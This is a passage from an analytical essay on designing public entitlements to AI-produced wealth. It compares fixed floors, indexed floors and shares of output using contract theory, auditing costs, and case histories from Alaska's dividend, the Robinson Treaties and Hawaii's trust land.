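Steven Cheung argued in *The Theory of Share Tenancy* (1969) that sharecropping need not waste effort, because the contract can state how much labour the tenant must supply. In Cheung's account, landlords and tenants choose between contracts by weighing the spreading of risk against the cost of negotiating and enforcing the terms. Joseph Stiglitz (1974), in "Incentives and Risk Sharing in Sharecropping", studied the case in which the landlord can't observe the tenant's effort. The tenant's income is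 then

αQ + β,

where Q is the harvest and α is the fraction the tenant keeps. With α at 1 and β negative, the tenant pays a fixed rent. With α at 0 and β positive, the tenant earns a wage and has no financial reason to work harder. Sharecropping lies in between and gives up some incentive in exchange for some insurance.

Here the company that runs the AI is the tenant and the public is the landlord. Suppose the company can spend $100 on equipment that will produce $110 of output. If it owes the public a fixed sum, it would gain $10 by investing, so it would invest. A 17% share of output would take $18.70 of the $110, so the company would lose $8.70 and wouldn't invest. A 17% share of profit would take only $1.70, so the company would still invest. A share of output therefore needs a deduction for investment, although a company can abuse any deduction by inflating its costs. Cheung's remedy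 would be to write the required investment into the contract, but a government would have to know which data centres were worth building.

Sharecropping appealed to farmers as insurance because they were poor and the landlord could more easily bear the losses of a bad year. The owners of AI, by contrast, both make the investment decisions and are much richer than most claimants. Owing a fixed payment gives them a stronger incentive to invest than owing a proportional share, and it puts the risk on the people best able to bear it. The theory of tenancy therefore favours a floor, as long as the owners can pay.

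The floor loses much of that advantage if the state pays for it with an ordinary tax. A flat tax on output would need a rate of 17% today, which discourages investment exactly as much as the share does. In the slump to $21 trillion, the rate would need to rise to 24.3%, just when investment was weakest. If output tripled, 5.7% would be enough. Only a tax bill that stays the same whatever a company produces avoids the problem, and a government would struggle to set one for a company that didn't exist last year.

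An owner's preference between a floor and a share also depends on the growth they expect. An owner who expects 15% growth should much prefer to pay a fixed floor, which would cost 0.5% of output after 25 years, while an owner who expects stagnation loses little by offering a share. Claimants can therefore learn something about a company's growth expectations from which of the two it resists.

### Five outcomes

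The next table shows what each person could buy in five versions of the reference economy, measured by today's cost of necessities. Output could fall by 30%, slightly worse than the American slump of 1929–33. It could stay the same, or triple, as it would after about 25 years of 4.5% annual growth. It could grow a hundredfold, which Moll and Imas calculate would take 30 years at 16.6%. In the fifth version, output triples in dollars but necessities also cost three times as much.

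| Outcome | Floor indexed to necessities | Floor fixed in dollars | 17% share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output × 0.7 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $10,500 |
| Output unchanged | $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Output × 3 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| Output × 100 | $15,000 | $15,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Output × 3, necessities × 3 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| **Worst outcome** | $15,000 | $5,000 | $10,500 |
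| **Largest regret** | $1,485,000 | $1,485,000 | $4,500 |

Regret is the difference between what people receive and what they would have received under the best of the three rules for that outcome. A drafter who wants the best worst case chooses the indexed floor, while one who wants the smallest possible regret chooses the share. The choice of the share doesn't depend on the hundredfold boom, because the floor's regret exceeds $4,500 once output is more than 30% above today's, which takes under eleven years at 2.5% annual growth.

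The floor fixed in dollars is never better for claimants than the indexed floor, and has by far the worst outcome. When output in dollars and the price of necessities both triple, the indexed floor and the share each pay $45,000, which buys what $15,000 buys today. The indexed floor still costs the payer 17% of output. A share gives some protection against expensive necessities, but only if output in dollars rises as fast as their price. If the price of necessities tripled while output stayed the same, the share would buy only what $5,000 buys today.

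The payer has the opposite regrets. In the slump, the floor costs $1.5 trillion more than the share. In the hundredfold boom, the share costs about $505 trillion more than the floor, although it still leaves the payer with 100 times as much as today.

### Counting losses near subsistence more heavily

Comparing regrets in dollars treats a hungry person's missed meal as equal to a few dollars a millionaire doesn't receive. Economists often correct for this with logarithmic utility, which measures well-being by the natural logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount. For someone with $15,000, losing $4,500 lowers utility by 0.36, while gaining $4,500 raises it by only 0.26.

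A stricter version counts only money above what people need to survive. The table assumes that survival costs $10,000 a year and that people have no income except the entitlement.

| How to measure the regret | Share, output × 0.7 | Indexed floor, output × 3 | Indexed floor, output × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | $4,500 | $30,000 | $1,485,000 |
| Logarithm of income | 0.36 | 1.10 | 4.61 |
| Logarithm of income above $10,000 | 2.30 | 1.95 | 5.70 |

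In dollars, the floor's regret in the hundredfold boom is 330 times the share's regret in the slump. With ordinary logarithms, it is 13 times as large. If the subsistence level is $10,000, the floor's regret when output triples is smaller than the share's regret in the slump, because the slump leaves a holder of the share with only $500 above subsistence instead of $5,000. At a subsistence level of $10,500 or more, the share's regret in the slump is infinite and exceeds the floor's regret in any boom.

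Regret doesn't account for how likely each outcome is, and a drafter with even rough probabilities should use them. Measured in dollars, a 1% chance of the hundredfold boom is worth more than avoiding a slump that is certain to happen. Measured in ordinary logarithms, it is worth as much as avoiding a 13% chance of a slump, and that figure falls to 2.5% with the $10,000 subsistence level. A drafter who takes the insiders' forecasts seriously could therefore still reasonably choose the floor, but only by giving great weight to what happens near subsistence.

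The share is less risky for people with other income. Someone who also earns $60,000 in wages loses 6% of their income when the share falls by $4,500, and can bear that risk for a chance at $45,000. The share is most dangerous to people who have nothing else to live on, which is the situation the entitlement is supposed to cover.

### Funding a basic income from AI profits

People sometimes offer a forecast of what AI can do as proof that a payment is affordable. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) calculates that AI must become about five to six times as productive as existing automation before its profits could fund a basic income of 11% of US output, or about $12,000 a year for each adult, without new taxes. AI would pass that level around 2028 if its productivity doubled every year from 2025, and around 2052 if it doubled every ten years.

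The model divides the economy into tasks. Machines do 42% of them, people do the rest, and no new kinds of job appear. The tasks complement one another, and investment keeps the capital stock at a steady ratio to output. As AI becomes more productive, it earns a larger fraction R of all output. The public receives a share Θ of that income, through taxes or ownership, and loses a fraction c of it to operating and oversight costs. The budget balances when

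B/Y = Θ × (1 − c) × R,

where B/Y is the basic income as a fraction of output. For Θ, Nayebi uses 14.5%, the middle of an estimated range for the effective federal tax rate on US companies. In the low-cost case c is 50%.

Those numbers leave 7.25% of AI's income for the payment, so AI would have to earn 152% of everything the economy produces to fund 11% of output, which is impossible. The threshold formula still gives an answer because it doesn't limit R to 100%. With the same inputs, AI's income reaches the whole of output when AI is about 3.6 times as productive as earlier automation. So at today's public share, no level of AI productivity in the model would pay for this basic income.

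A larger public share changes the result. The next table uses the same model with c at 50%.

| Public share of AI profits | AI productivity needed | AI income needed, part of output |
|---|---|---|
| 14.5% | 4.8 times | 152% (impossible) |
| 33% | 2.8 times | 67% |
| 50% | 2.1 times | 44% |
| 100% | 1.3 times | 22% |

The public share would have to be at least 22%, and 22% would be enough only if AI earned all of output. If costs took 75% instead of 50%, even a third of the profits would be too little. In the most extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, all capital, including buildings and ordinary machines, earns 54.8% of income in 2030. If AI alone earned that much, the public would need 40% of it to fund this basic income and 62% to fund the $15,000 reference floor.

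Nayebi also finds that weak competition lowers the threshold, because companies with more market power make larger profits for the public to share. This is plausible, but the effect in the model is implausibly large. The model treats the AI companies' profit margin as a fraction of the whole economy, so with the figures used, a monopoly's profit would equal all of output. A monopoly would also raise prices for the people receiving the basic income.

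Much of the difficulty comes from holding the payment at 11% of output, which makes it a share. If the law instead set the payment at $12,000 per adult and raised it only with prices, it would take 3.7% of output once output had tripled. The public's present 14.5% could then cover it if AI earned about 51% of output.

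## Checking that a share is paid, compared with checking a floor

A bank statement is enough to check whether a minimum floor has been paid. A share of a company's profits is harder to check, because the company knows its profits before the public does and can pay less by reporting lower profits.

### What an audit costs

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asked how two people should agree to divide an uncertain income that only one of them can see. The other can learn the true figure only through an audit, which costs money. Economists call this costly state verification.

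If the payer could pay less after a bad year and nobody checked, the payer would report a bad year every time. The payment therefore has to be the same in every unaudited year, and the payer must accept an audit to pay less. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract audits only the worst outcomes. Ordinary debt works this way, since the borrower owes a fixed sum and the lender inspects the books only after a default. Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, also found that standard debt was the best contract in a simple model of lending.

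Suppose a company's yearly income is equally likely to be $12 billion, $60 billion, $100 billion or $148 billion, and an audit costs $1 billion. The public could claim 30% of the income or a fixed $28 billion.

| Company's income | 30% share pays | Fixed claim pays |
|---|---|---|
| $12 billion | $3.6 billion | $12 billion (default) |
| $60 billion | $18 billion | $28 billion |
| $100 billion | $30 billion | $28 billion |
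| $148 billion | $44.4 billion | $28 billion |
| **Average** | **$24 billion** | **$24 billion** |

Without audits, a company that owed the share would always report $12 billion and pay $3.6 billion. In its best year this would save it $40.8 billion. The public therefore has to audit every report, at a cost of $1 billion a year. (A report of $148 billion would need no audit if everyone knew that the company couldn't earn more, but real companies have no known maximum.) With the fixed claim, the public audits only when the company fails to pay in full. That happens one year in four, so audits cost $250 million a year on average. A company that earned $100 billion would gain nothing by claiming it couldn't pay, because the audit would reveal its earnings.

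In Townsend's model, the payer is the one who wants protection against a bad year, and debt is the best contract even though it gives the payer little protection. With AI-produced wealth, the claimants need protection more than the payer does, which strengthens the case for a fixed claim. But Gale and Hellwig found that firms with fixed debts invest less than is ideal whenever there is some chance of a costly bankruptcy.

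A floor owed by the state still requires audits. If the treasury pays for the floor by taxing AI profits, the tax office has to check those profits, but a claimant can demand $15,000 even if the office checks them badly. A floor that only tops up low incomes is much harder to run, because officials also have to check the incomes of millions of claimants.

### Cheaper ways to check a share

Townsend also showed that random audits can work better than fixed rules about when to audit. Suppose a company caught cheating has to pay what it owes plus a fine of twice what it withheld. With a one-in-three chance of an audit, cheating brings no gain on average. Auditing the share in the example would then cost about $333 million a year instead of $1 billion. Random audits after a default would also cut the cost of auditing the fixed claim to about $83 million a year, but its cost advantage over the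 share would shrink from $750 million a year to $250 million.

This works only if the auditors are usually right. Duncan and Nolan (2019), in *Disputes, debt, and equity*, studied audits that sometimes contradict an honest report. When audits can make that mistake, rare audits with heavy fines are dangerous for an honest payer who has had a bad year. In their model, accurate audits favour contracts that resemble shares, while inaccurate audits favour debt. A drafter who wants a share should therefore look for a base that auditors can measure well, even if another base would follow AI wealth more closely.

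A statute can apply the share to the profits in a company's published accounts, because a company wants to show high profits to investors and low ones to the tax office. Since 2023 the United States has charged its largest companies a minimum tax of 15% on the profits in their financial accounts. A company can still understate those profits, but it risks lowering its stock price.

Payments on stock are easier to check than payments set as a share of profit. Every share of the same class receives the same dividend, so a company can't pay its private owners a dividend without paying a public fund at the same rate. The owners can still take money out in other ways, such as by selling the company's chips cheaply to another firm they control. Growiec and colleagues nevertheless expect owners to behave worse under a capital tax than under universal basic capital, because a tax rewards them for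 hiding capital, moving it abroad or misstating its value.

Basing a charge on metered use avoids most disputes about the numbers. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that utilities already measure the electricity and water that data centres use, and that Virginia has approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity. Separating AI from other uses is much harder, because the electricity that runs a search engine may also produce data for training a model. Companies can also move their computing to wherever the charge is lowest.

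The larger problem is that electricity is a poor measure of wealth. If chips become ten times as efficient, a data centre can produce ten times as much and pay the same charge. The rates would also be absurdly high. Suppose data centres in the reference economy used a trillion kilowatt-hours a year, about a quarter of what the United States uses now. Funding the $15,000 floor would then require a charge of $5.10 per kilowatt-hour, dozens of times the price of the electricity.

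A charge on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write, would follow the use of AI more closely. But only the AI company sees the whole process that produces them, so it can misreport the count. Irwin and colleagues would require the cloud company that runs the model to count the tokens. The cloud company would first test the model from the outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and if that failed too, it would inspect the model from the inside. A company that owns both the model and the computers would have the same duties under their proposal, so it would be auditing itself.

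### How a base shrinks on paper

A contract can let the payer subtract so much that the claimant gets nothing, even if an auditor confirms every figure in the account. In 1983 Paramount Pictures took an option on a film idea by the humorist Art Buchwald about a foreign ruler stranded in America. After the studio released *Coming to America* in 1988, Buchwald and the producer Alain Bernheim sued. A Los Angeles judge ruled in 1990 that the film came from Buchwald's idea, so the two men were entitled to a percentage of its net profits. The film had sold more than $280 million of tickets worldwide, but by Paramount's accounting it had no net profits.

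Suppose a film brings a studio $150 million. Under a contract of this kind, the studio first deducts a 35% distribution fee, or $52.5 million. It then deducts $35 million for advertising plus 10% of that for overheads, $50 million for production plus 15% of that for overheads, and $5 million in interest. The deductions come to $153.5 million, so on paper the film has lost $3.5 million. If distribution and overheads actually cost $15 million, the studio has made $45 million. Someone owed 5% of the net profit gets nothing, while someone owed 5% of the receipts gets $7.5 million.

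In *Buchwald v. Paramount*, the judge found several of the deductions unconscionable, including overhead charges unrelated to the studio's actual costs. In 1992 he awarded Buchwald $150,000 and Bernheim $750,000, and the parties settled before an appeal court ruled. Better auditing would not have helped, because Paramount's formula was in the contract.

Governments that own minerals have long had to choose between charging royalties on gross value and on net profit. Suppose a mine sells 100,000 tonnes of copper at $10,000 a tonne, for $1 billion, and has costs of $750 million. A royalty of 5% on gross value and one of 20% on net profit both bring in $50 million. To check the first, an inspector needs the weight and purity of the metal and a price that commodity exchanges publish every day. To check the second, the inspector has to go through $750 million of costs. If the owner pays a sister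 company $200 million for equipment worth $100 million, this inflates costs by $100 million and cuts the royalty on net profit to $30 million, while the royalty on gross value doesn't change.

A gross royalty can close mines, though. If copper fell to $7,500 a tonne, this mine would break even before the royalty and still owe $37.5 million. A share of AI output has the same drawback, and allowing deductions for investment brings back the problem of inflated costs. Alberta reduces the drawback in its oil sands by charging a small percentage of gross revenue until a project has recovered its costs. After that, the project pays the larger of the gross royalty and a much higher percentage of net revenue, so a company can't reduce its bill to nothing by reporting high costs.

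Multinational companies can shrink one country's base without overspending. Suppose an AI company makes $50 billion in profit from customers in a country but has transferred its models to a subsidiary in a tax haven. If the local business pays that subsidiary $40 billion a year to use the models, a 17% share of its profit drops from $8.5 billion to $1.7 billion. Tax rules require the price that unrelated companies would agree on, but nobody knows that price for a model the company licenses to no one else. Growiec and colleagues suspect that the price of AI services is easier to manipulate than the rent on hardware, which is another reason to avoid using software income as the base. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals moved 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015.

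A statute can start from a company's worldwide accounts, where payments between subsidiaries cancel out. If the company earns $200 billion worldwide and makes a quarter of its sales in a country, that country can count $50 billion as its base, wherever the models are registered. Most American states already use sales to work out their part of a company's profit. The method works less well for a country that can't see the worldwide accounts or make a foreign company pay.

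Companies can't easily hide a whole country's output, but a state that owes a share of it also produces the statistics. In 2005 Argentina gave its creditors securities that paid out when the economy grew fast enough. In 2014 it changed the base year of its output figures, and growth for 2013 came out below the threshold. Investors sued in London, and in 2023 the High Court ordered Argentina to pay them about €1.3 billion. The investors had a detailed contract and could afford years of litigation. People who live on a share of output would need the statute to fix the method of measurement and an independent body to apply it. A floor indexed to prices needs similar protection because a government can also tamper with a price index, but that affects only the yearly increase.

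### Alaska's fund and its dividend

In Alaska, anyone can work out the yearly dividend that state law prescribes, but residents have received much less than that in most years since 2016.

Alaska's constitution generally forbids the legislature to dedicate revenue to a particular purpose, because its framers wanted legislators and the governor to keep control of spending. In 1976, with large oil revenues on the way, voters approved an exception, an amendment that puts at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, lease rentals and related income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund's managers may use the principal only for investments that produce income. That income goes to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law".

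In 1980 Alaska's legislature decided to pay a dividend that rose with the number of years a person had lived in the state. The US Supreme Court struck this down in 1982 because it treated residents unequally, and the state paid everyone $1,000 instead. The dividend formula takes 21% of the fund's total net income over the last five years, halves it, and divides the result by the number of eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion a year for five years, 21% of the $20 billion total would be $4.2 billion, and half of that divided among 600,000 eligible residents would be $3,500 each.

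The state followed the formula until 2016, when it had a severe budget shortfall. The legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed all but $696 million of it. Each resident received $1,022, about half of what they had expected.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the words "unless otherwise provided by law" allowed the legislature to dedicate the fund's income to dividends, so the transfer should be automatic and no governor could veto it. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), holding that the 1976 amendment did not exempt the fund's income from the general ban on dedicating revenue. Dividends therefore need a new appropriation every year, which the governor can veto like any other. The principal is much safer, because spending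 it would require another constitutional amendment.

In 2018 the legislature limited the state's yearly draw from the fund to a percentage of its average market value over five years, initially 5.25% and now 5%. This makes the total easier to predict than a formula based on yearly income, but doesn't determine how much of it residents receive. The old dividend formula remained law, but legislators have mostly ignored it. In 2021 a compromise budget included a $1,100 dividend, less than half of what Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed, according to Alaska Public Media (2021). One legislator who voted for it feared that a larger draw would threaten the fund's long-term health. The Chilkat Valley News reports that since 2020 the dividend has been larger in election years.

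The latest dividend, in October 2026, was $1,000, with an extra $200 for energy costs. Nearly 600,000 people were due to receive it, according to the Office of the Alaska Governor's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The formula would have given each of them roughly $3,800, according to the Miami Herald.

The fund itself has done very well. Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts it at $91.9 billion, or about $153,000 for each dividend recipient. A 5% payout would be almost $7,700 per person. Most of the money paid out now goes to public services, and the fund supplies about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. Alaska has no income tax or statewide sales tax, so legislators who wanted to restore the full dividend would have to introduce one, cut services or draw more from the fund.

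Residents get something for the money they lose, but an equal cut takes a larger part of a small income. Keithley (2026), in *Once you see the math on this, you can't unsee it*, calculates that cutting dividends to close the budget gap takes two and a half times as large a percentage of income from middle-income households as from the richest fifth. Keithley campaigns for the dividend, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. When the dividend is $2,800 less than the formula gives, someone who lives on $20,000 a year loses 14% of that income, while someone with $200,000 loses 1.4%.

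The 1976 amendment protected the state's savings but not the residents' income from them. A fixed dividend of $1,000, indexed to prices, would have needed the same yearly appropriation and could have met the same veto. A floor that claimants can enforce in court, as in Germany, has legal protection that neither kind of dividend had in Alaska. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins wants to change the constitution's provision on the fund, and the campaigner Keithley, in *The fiscal amendment* (2026), asks for the dividend to be written into the constitution as well.

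### Holding a share as property

Trammell and Ho arrange schemes by how much control they give people over the capital that produces their income.

| Scheme | What people control |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing, because the owners decide whether to give |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate companies |
| Public wealth fund | The same votes, and through the state a shareholder's power over companies |
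| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with dividends and voting rights |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Actual equipment, which each owner can redirect, shut down or even destroy |

A public fund gives people more control than a tax-funded income because the fund keeps its votes and dividends if the company moves abroad. Universal basic capital lets people hold shares in the company directly, without the state in between. The destruction switches would let people withdraw machines from production, as workers withdraw their labour in a strike. Trammell and Ho include the switches to show how far control could go, but concede that the idea might sound cartoonish and that putting such mechanisms in critical infrastructure would be immensely risky if they were badly designed. They also warn that this ranking by control isn't strict, since a fund that votes a very large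 block of shares may influence a company more than millions of small shareholders can.

Alaska's fund comes in the middle of the table, and the governor was able to cut its dividend because the state stands between the residents and the capital. Some Alaskans also own shares in Native corporations. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska's Native peoples by transferring land and money to these new corporations and giving each eligible person stock, usually 100 shares. A governor can't veto the corporations' dividends, but their directors can decide not to pay any, and people born after the settlement generally have shares only if they inherited them or the existing shareholders voted to include them. Ownership also didn't prevent disputes about the base. The law required the regional corporations to share 70% of certain resource revenues with one another, and they spent years in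 court over which costs they could deduct first.

People may also sell their individual shares. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for stock in state companies. Many sold theirs for very little or put them into investment funds that collapsed, and a small number of buyers ended up with much of the country's industry. Congress barred the sale of the Native corporations' stock for 20 years, and later extended the ban but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. An AI scheme would need a similar rule and a ban on borrowing against the shares, or many people would soon lose their shares.

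The US Constitution requires the government to compensate people when it takes their property, including shares, but the government can usually reduce a statutory benefit without paying anything. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court upheld the decision to stop the pension of a man deported for past membership of the Communist Party, although he had paid Social Security taxes for 19 years. The Court held that workers do not acquire a property right in their future pensions.

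Even if a legislature can't take people's shares, it can tax the income from them. If someone's shares pay $15,000 a year, an 80% tax on dividends leaves $3,000. The best protection is to give the public the same class of stock that rich people hold, so that a tax on dividends hurts both groups. This may not be enough, since a legislature can exempt the rich, but the rich would at least have to ask for the exemption openly.

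Rich states already support many people who don't work, so people may not need to own capital to be safe. Trammell and Ho think taxpayers sustain this support partly by policing one another. If one rich citizen cheats, the others' taxes fund the courts that make him pay. In principle, that arrangement could continue after human work lost most of its value. People who wanted more security could also buy stock with their basic income. Trammell and Ho accept, however, that many would save too little and that society may benefit when ownership is widespread.

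American pensions give this view some support. Retirees have no property right in Social Security, but it has paid monthly benefits since 1940. Part of the reason may be that Congress doesn't have to approve the pensions each year. They continue if legislators do nothing, at least until the trust fund runs out, which official projections put in the early 2030s. Alaska's dividend, by contrast, stops unless legislators and the governor approve it each year.

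Votes alone were not enough to secure the full dividend in Alaska. Nearly every voter there receives the dividend, and many would gain from a larger one, but for most of a decade their representatives have set it below the amount given by the formula. Those voters also use the schools and roads that the money now pays for, and most also earn wages. People with no other income would probably fight much harder for the payment, but they would also suffer more if they lost.

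## Changing the terms later

Suppose a legislature creates an entitlement to AI-produced wealth and then doesn't change the law for 25 years. Prices rise by 2% a year, and output per person grows by 3% a year after inflation. The table shows the value in today's money of a payment that starts at $15,000, and who would need a new law to change it.

| Entitlement | Value after 25 years | Who needs a new law | Who gains from delay |
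|---|---|---|---|
| Floor fixed in dollars | $9,100 | Claimants, to stop it from falling | Payer |
| Floor indexed to prices | $15,000 | Claimants, to receive part of the growth | Payer |
| 17% share of output | $31,400 | Payer, to pay less | Claimants |
| Either form, if legislators must approve each payment | Nothing | Claimants, every year | Payer |

To become law, a bill in the US Congress usually needs a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's signature, so a determined minority can keep the default in place. The federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009 and was still at that level 16 years later, although polls regularly found majorities in favour of an increase.

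The difficulty of passing laws protects claimants who hold a share. But a payer who wants to pay less doesn't have to repeal the share, because a small amendment can have most of the same effect. A cap of $20,000 per person would cost claimants nothing on the day it passed. With the growth and inflation assumed here, the payment would reach the cap in six years, and from then on the share would be a floor fixed in dollars.

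### Lobbying for slower increases

Growiec and colleagues predict that owners of capital would oppose tying a basic income to output or capital income and would lobby for it to grow more slowly than either. When capital taxes fund a basic income, the owners keep the capital and pay out part of what it earns, so they gain whenever the payment lags. Universal basic capital needs no indexation rule, so owners would have less to lobby about.

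The amounts at stake start small. Suppose prices are stable, output in the reference economy grows by 5% a year, and owners persuade the legislature to raise the payment by only 3% a year. In the first year each claimant gets $15,450 instead of $15,750, a loss of $300. After 25 years each gets $31,400 instead of $50,800, and total payments have fallen from 17% of output to 10.5%. The owners then keep an extra $6.6 trillion a year. They could still truthfully say that the payment had risen every year.

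Growiec and colleagues call the prediction speculative, and their model leaves out politics, so it can't test it. The economist Mancur Olson gave a general reason to believe it in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Few people would protest over $300. But retired people are a very large group and have often defended their pensions well, although British governments have more than once changed how pensions rise. People who lived entirely on a basic income would have at least as much reason to fight for it.

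### The Robinson Treaties

In Canada, a government promised in writing to raise a payment when it could afford to, then left it unchanged for about 150 years.

The Anishinaabe are Indigenous people of the upper Great Lakes. In the 1840s the colonial government began issuing mining licences on their land without a treaty. According to the Supreme Court of Canada in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), about 100 Anishinaabe protested at a mine in November 1849. The governor general ordered their arrest and told the provincial government to make a treaty.

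The government's negotiator, William Benjamin Robinson, had little money to offer. Other treaties of the time paid about $10 per person a year, but the province was in a financial crisis and a commission had described the land as "vast but sterile". The commission recommended a smaller annuity, with a promise of more if anyone found new wealth there. In September 1850 Robinson offered the Huron and Superior groups £2,000 each up front, plus perpetual annuities of £600 for the Huron group and £500 for the Superior group, or about $1.70 and $1.60 per person. Chief Shingwaukonse, who led the Huron delegation, asked three times for $10 per person. Robinson refused, and said that those who didn't sign would get nothing. The chiefs signed, and gave up more than 100,000 square kilometres.

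An AI company that isn't yet profitable might offer the public a similar bargain, with a small payment now and more if the business succeeds. The Windfall Clause at least sets rates and thresholds. The Robinson Treaties promised only that the government would raise the annuity "from time to time" if the land produced enough for it to do so "without incurring loss". They limited each person's annuity to £1 (about $4 at the time), or any further sum that the queen "may be graciously pleased to order".

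The treaties were far more exact about cuts. If either group's population fell below two-thirds of its 1850 level, its annuity would shrink in proportion, with no judgment required. A fall in the Huron group from 1,422 people to 711 would have cut its annuity from £600 to £300.

After years of petitions from the chiefs, Canada raised the annuity to $4 per person in 1875. The chiefs also won arrears for the years since 1850, because the land had produced enough revenue for an earlier increase. But Canada, Ontario and Quebec took their dispute over who should pay these arrears to the British Empire's highest court, and payment began only in 1903. The annuity never rose again. According to evidence at trial, the two annuities had about 43,500 beneficiaries in 2017, so at $4 each they cost roughly $174,000 a year in total.

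### Why the government never raised it again

The treaties set no date for a review, so the government could put one off indefinitely. The government also kept the accounts and decided for itself whether the land had produced enough. When the Superior group's claim finally went to trial, teams of economists spent months presenting rival estimates of what the government had earned from the land since 1850.

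Responsibility was also divided. After Canada became a federation in 1867, Ontario collected the revenue from the land while the federal government paid the annuities. The federal government would have had to fund any increase without receiving that revenue, and Ontario had no annuity to raise. An AI entitlement could easily have the same defect, for example if one country taxed the AI companies and another had to support the workers they had displaced.

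The claimants had very little power to insist. Until 1960, most First Nations people could not vote in federal elections without giving up their legal status as Indians. From 1927 to 1951, federal law made it an offence to raise money for a claim against the government without official permission.

The mention of £1 probably did harm too, because an official could read the treaties and conclude that the government had met its obligation in 1875. Delay also made it more expensive to start increasing the payments. If the government had announced an increase in 1950, the chiefs would have asked what it owed for the previous 75 years.

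For most of this time, the promise of increases was worth no more than no promise at all. Treaty 8, which covers northern Alberta and nearby areas, has paid $5 per person a year since 1899. Farrell (2026), in *Alberta First Nation sues Ottawa over $5 treaty annuity, argues amount stuck*, reports that the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation is suing for more. Its chief, Allan Adam, says his ancestors expected the benefits to keep their value. The Robinson nations had an easier argument in court because their treaties expressly mentioned increases.

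Ontario's lawyers argued that the judge should read an inflation adjustment into the Robinson Treaties. She refused, because the treaties' promise of increases already covered inflation. The adjustment would have brought the $4 annuity to about $100 today, much less than a claim based on what the land had earned.

### What the courts ordered

The Superior nations sued in 2001 and the Huron nations in 2014. The trial judge, Patricia Hennessy, ruled in 2018 that the government owed them a "fair share" of its net revenue from the land's resources. In July 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously rejected that reading, which would have turned the annuity into a share. The judges held that the government had to raise the annuity to $4 once revenue allowed. Beyond that, it must consider from time to time whether it can afford an increase, and then decide on an amount honourably. Courts may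 review its decision.

Justice Mahmud Jamal wrote that the government had "lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'". A post on the Canadian law blog ABlawg (2024) predicts that those words will be remembered for decades. Yet the court still gave the government six months to agree on compensation with the Superior nations or choose a figure itself, because it thought elected governments should weigh a treaty debt against everyone else's needs. The South African judges had declined to set an amount of water for much the same reason.

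The Huron nations had already settled their past claims in 2023, when Canada and Ontario agreed to pay them $10 billion, half each. That is about $334,000 for each person counted in 2017, although the money goes to a trust. The annuity of $4 per person per year adds up to about $600 since 1875.

The Superior nations did less well. They claimed $126 billion at trial and asked for $35.7 billion in January 2025, after Canada and Ontario had offered a combined $3 billion. The talks failed, and on 27 January the two governments set the amount at $3.6 billion, or about $266,000 per person. The governments had gone 149 years without deciding on another increase, and made this decision six months after a court imposed a deadline.

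Hennessy reviewed that decision in *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice. The chiefs complained that government negotiators had no authority to agree to anything, and several said the meetings had only let them "blow off steam". She called their frustration understandable, but found that the amount fell within the range of honourable results and left it in place. The governments had estimated their gains from the land, taken a percentage, and added something for needs and other matters that are hard to measure. The nations therefore received something close to a share of the revenue, at a rate the governments chose.

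That February 2026 ruling did not end the dispute. Six of the twelve Superior nations have received their money. The other six say they never gave up their land, and their portions are on hold until they settle those claims. Netmizaaggamig Nishnaabeg, one of these six, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its 7.38%, about $266 million, is secure and earning interest. Whitesand First Nation's *Robinson-Superior Treaty of 1850 Annuity Augmentation Claim* lists the case as continuing. The federal government welcomed the 2024 judgment, according to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note*, but 19 months later the annuity was still $4.

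People living on a basic income could not count on similar help from the courts. Canada's constitution has protected treaty rights since 1982, and judges resolve doubts about old treaties in favour of the Indigenous signatories. The Supreme Court also held that Ontario's time limits for lawsuits did not apply. Claimants under an ordinary statute have none of these advantages. If a legislature failed to raise a payment for 20 years, they would usually have no right to compensation for those years. The Anishinaabe had also given up land in exchange for the annuity, whereas a court might regard a basic income as a benefit that the state was free to change.

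### Hawaii's 20%

In Hawaii the claimants started with a percentage, and the state replaced it with a fixed sum.

When Hawaii became a state in 1959, the United States transferred to it most of the land that had belonged to the Hawaiian kingdom's crown and government. The state holds this land in trust for five purposes, one of which is to better the conditions of Native Hawaiians. In 1978 voters amended the state constitution to create the Office of Hawaiian Affairs, whose elected trustees manage a "pro rata portion" of the trust's income for Native Hawaiians. The constitution gave no percentage, and in 1980 the legislature set it at 20%, or one-fifth for one of the five purposes.

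The 1980 law applied the 20% to "all funds derived from the public land trust". The Office thought this included income from airports and harbours on trust land, and damages the state had collected for illegal sand mining, but state officials disagreed. In *Trustees of the Office of Hawaiian Affairs v. Yamasaki* (1987), the Hawaii Supreme Court declined to settle the dispute because it found nothing in the statute to let judges decide which income counted.

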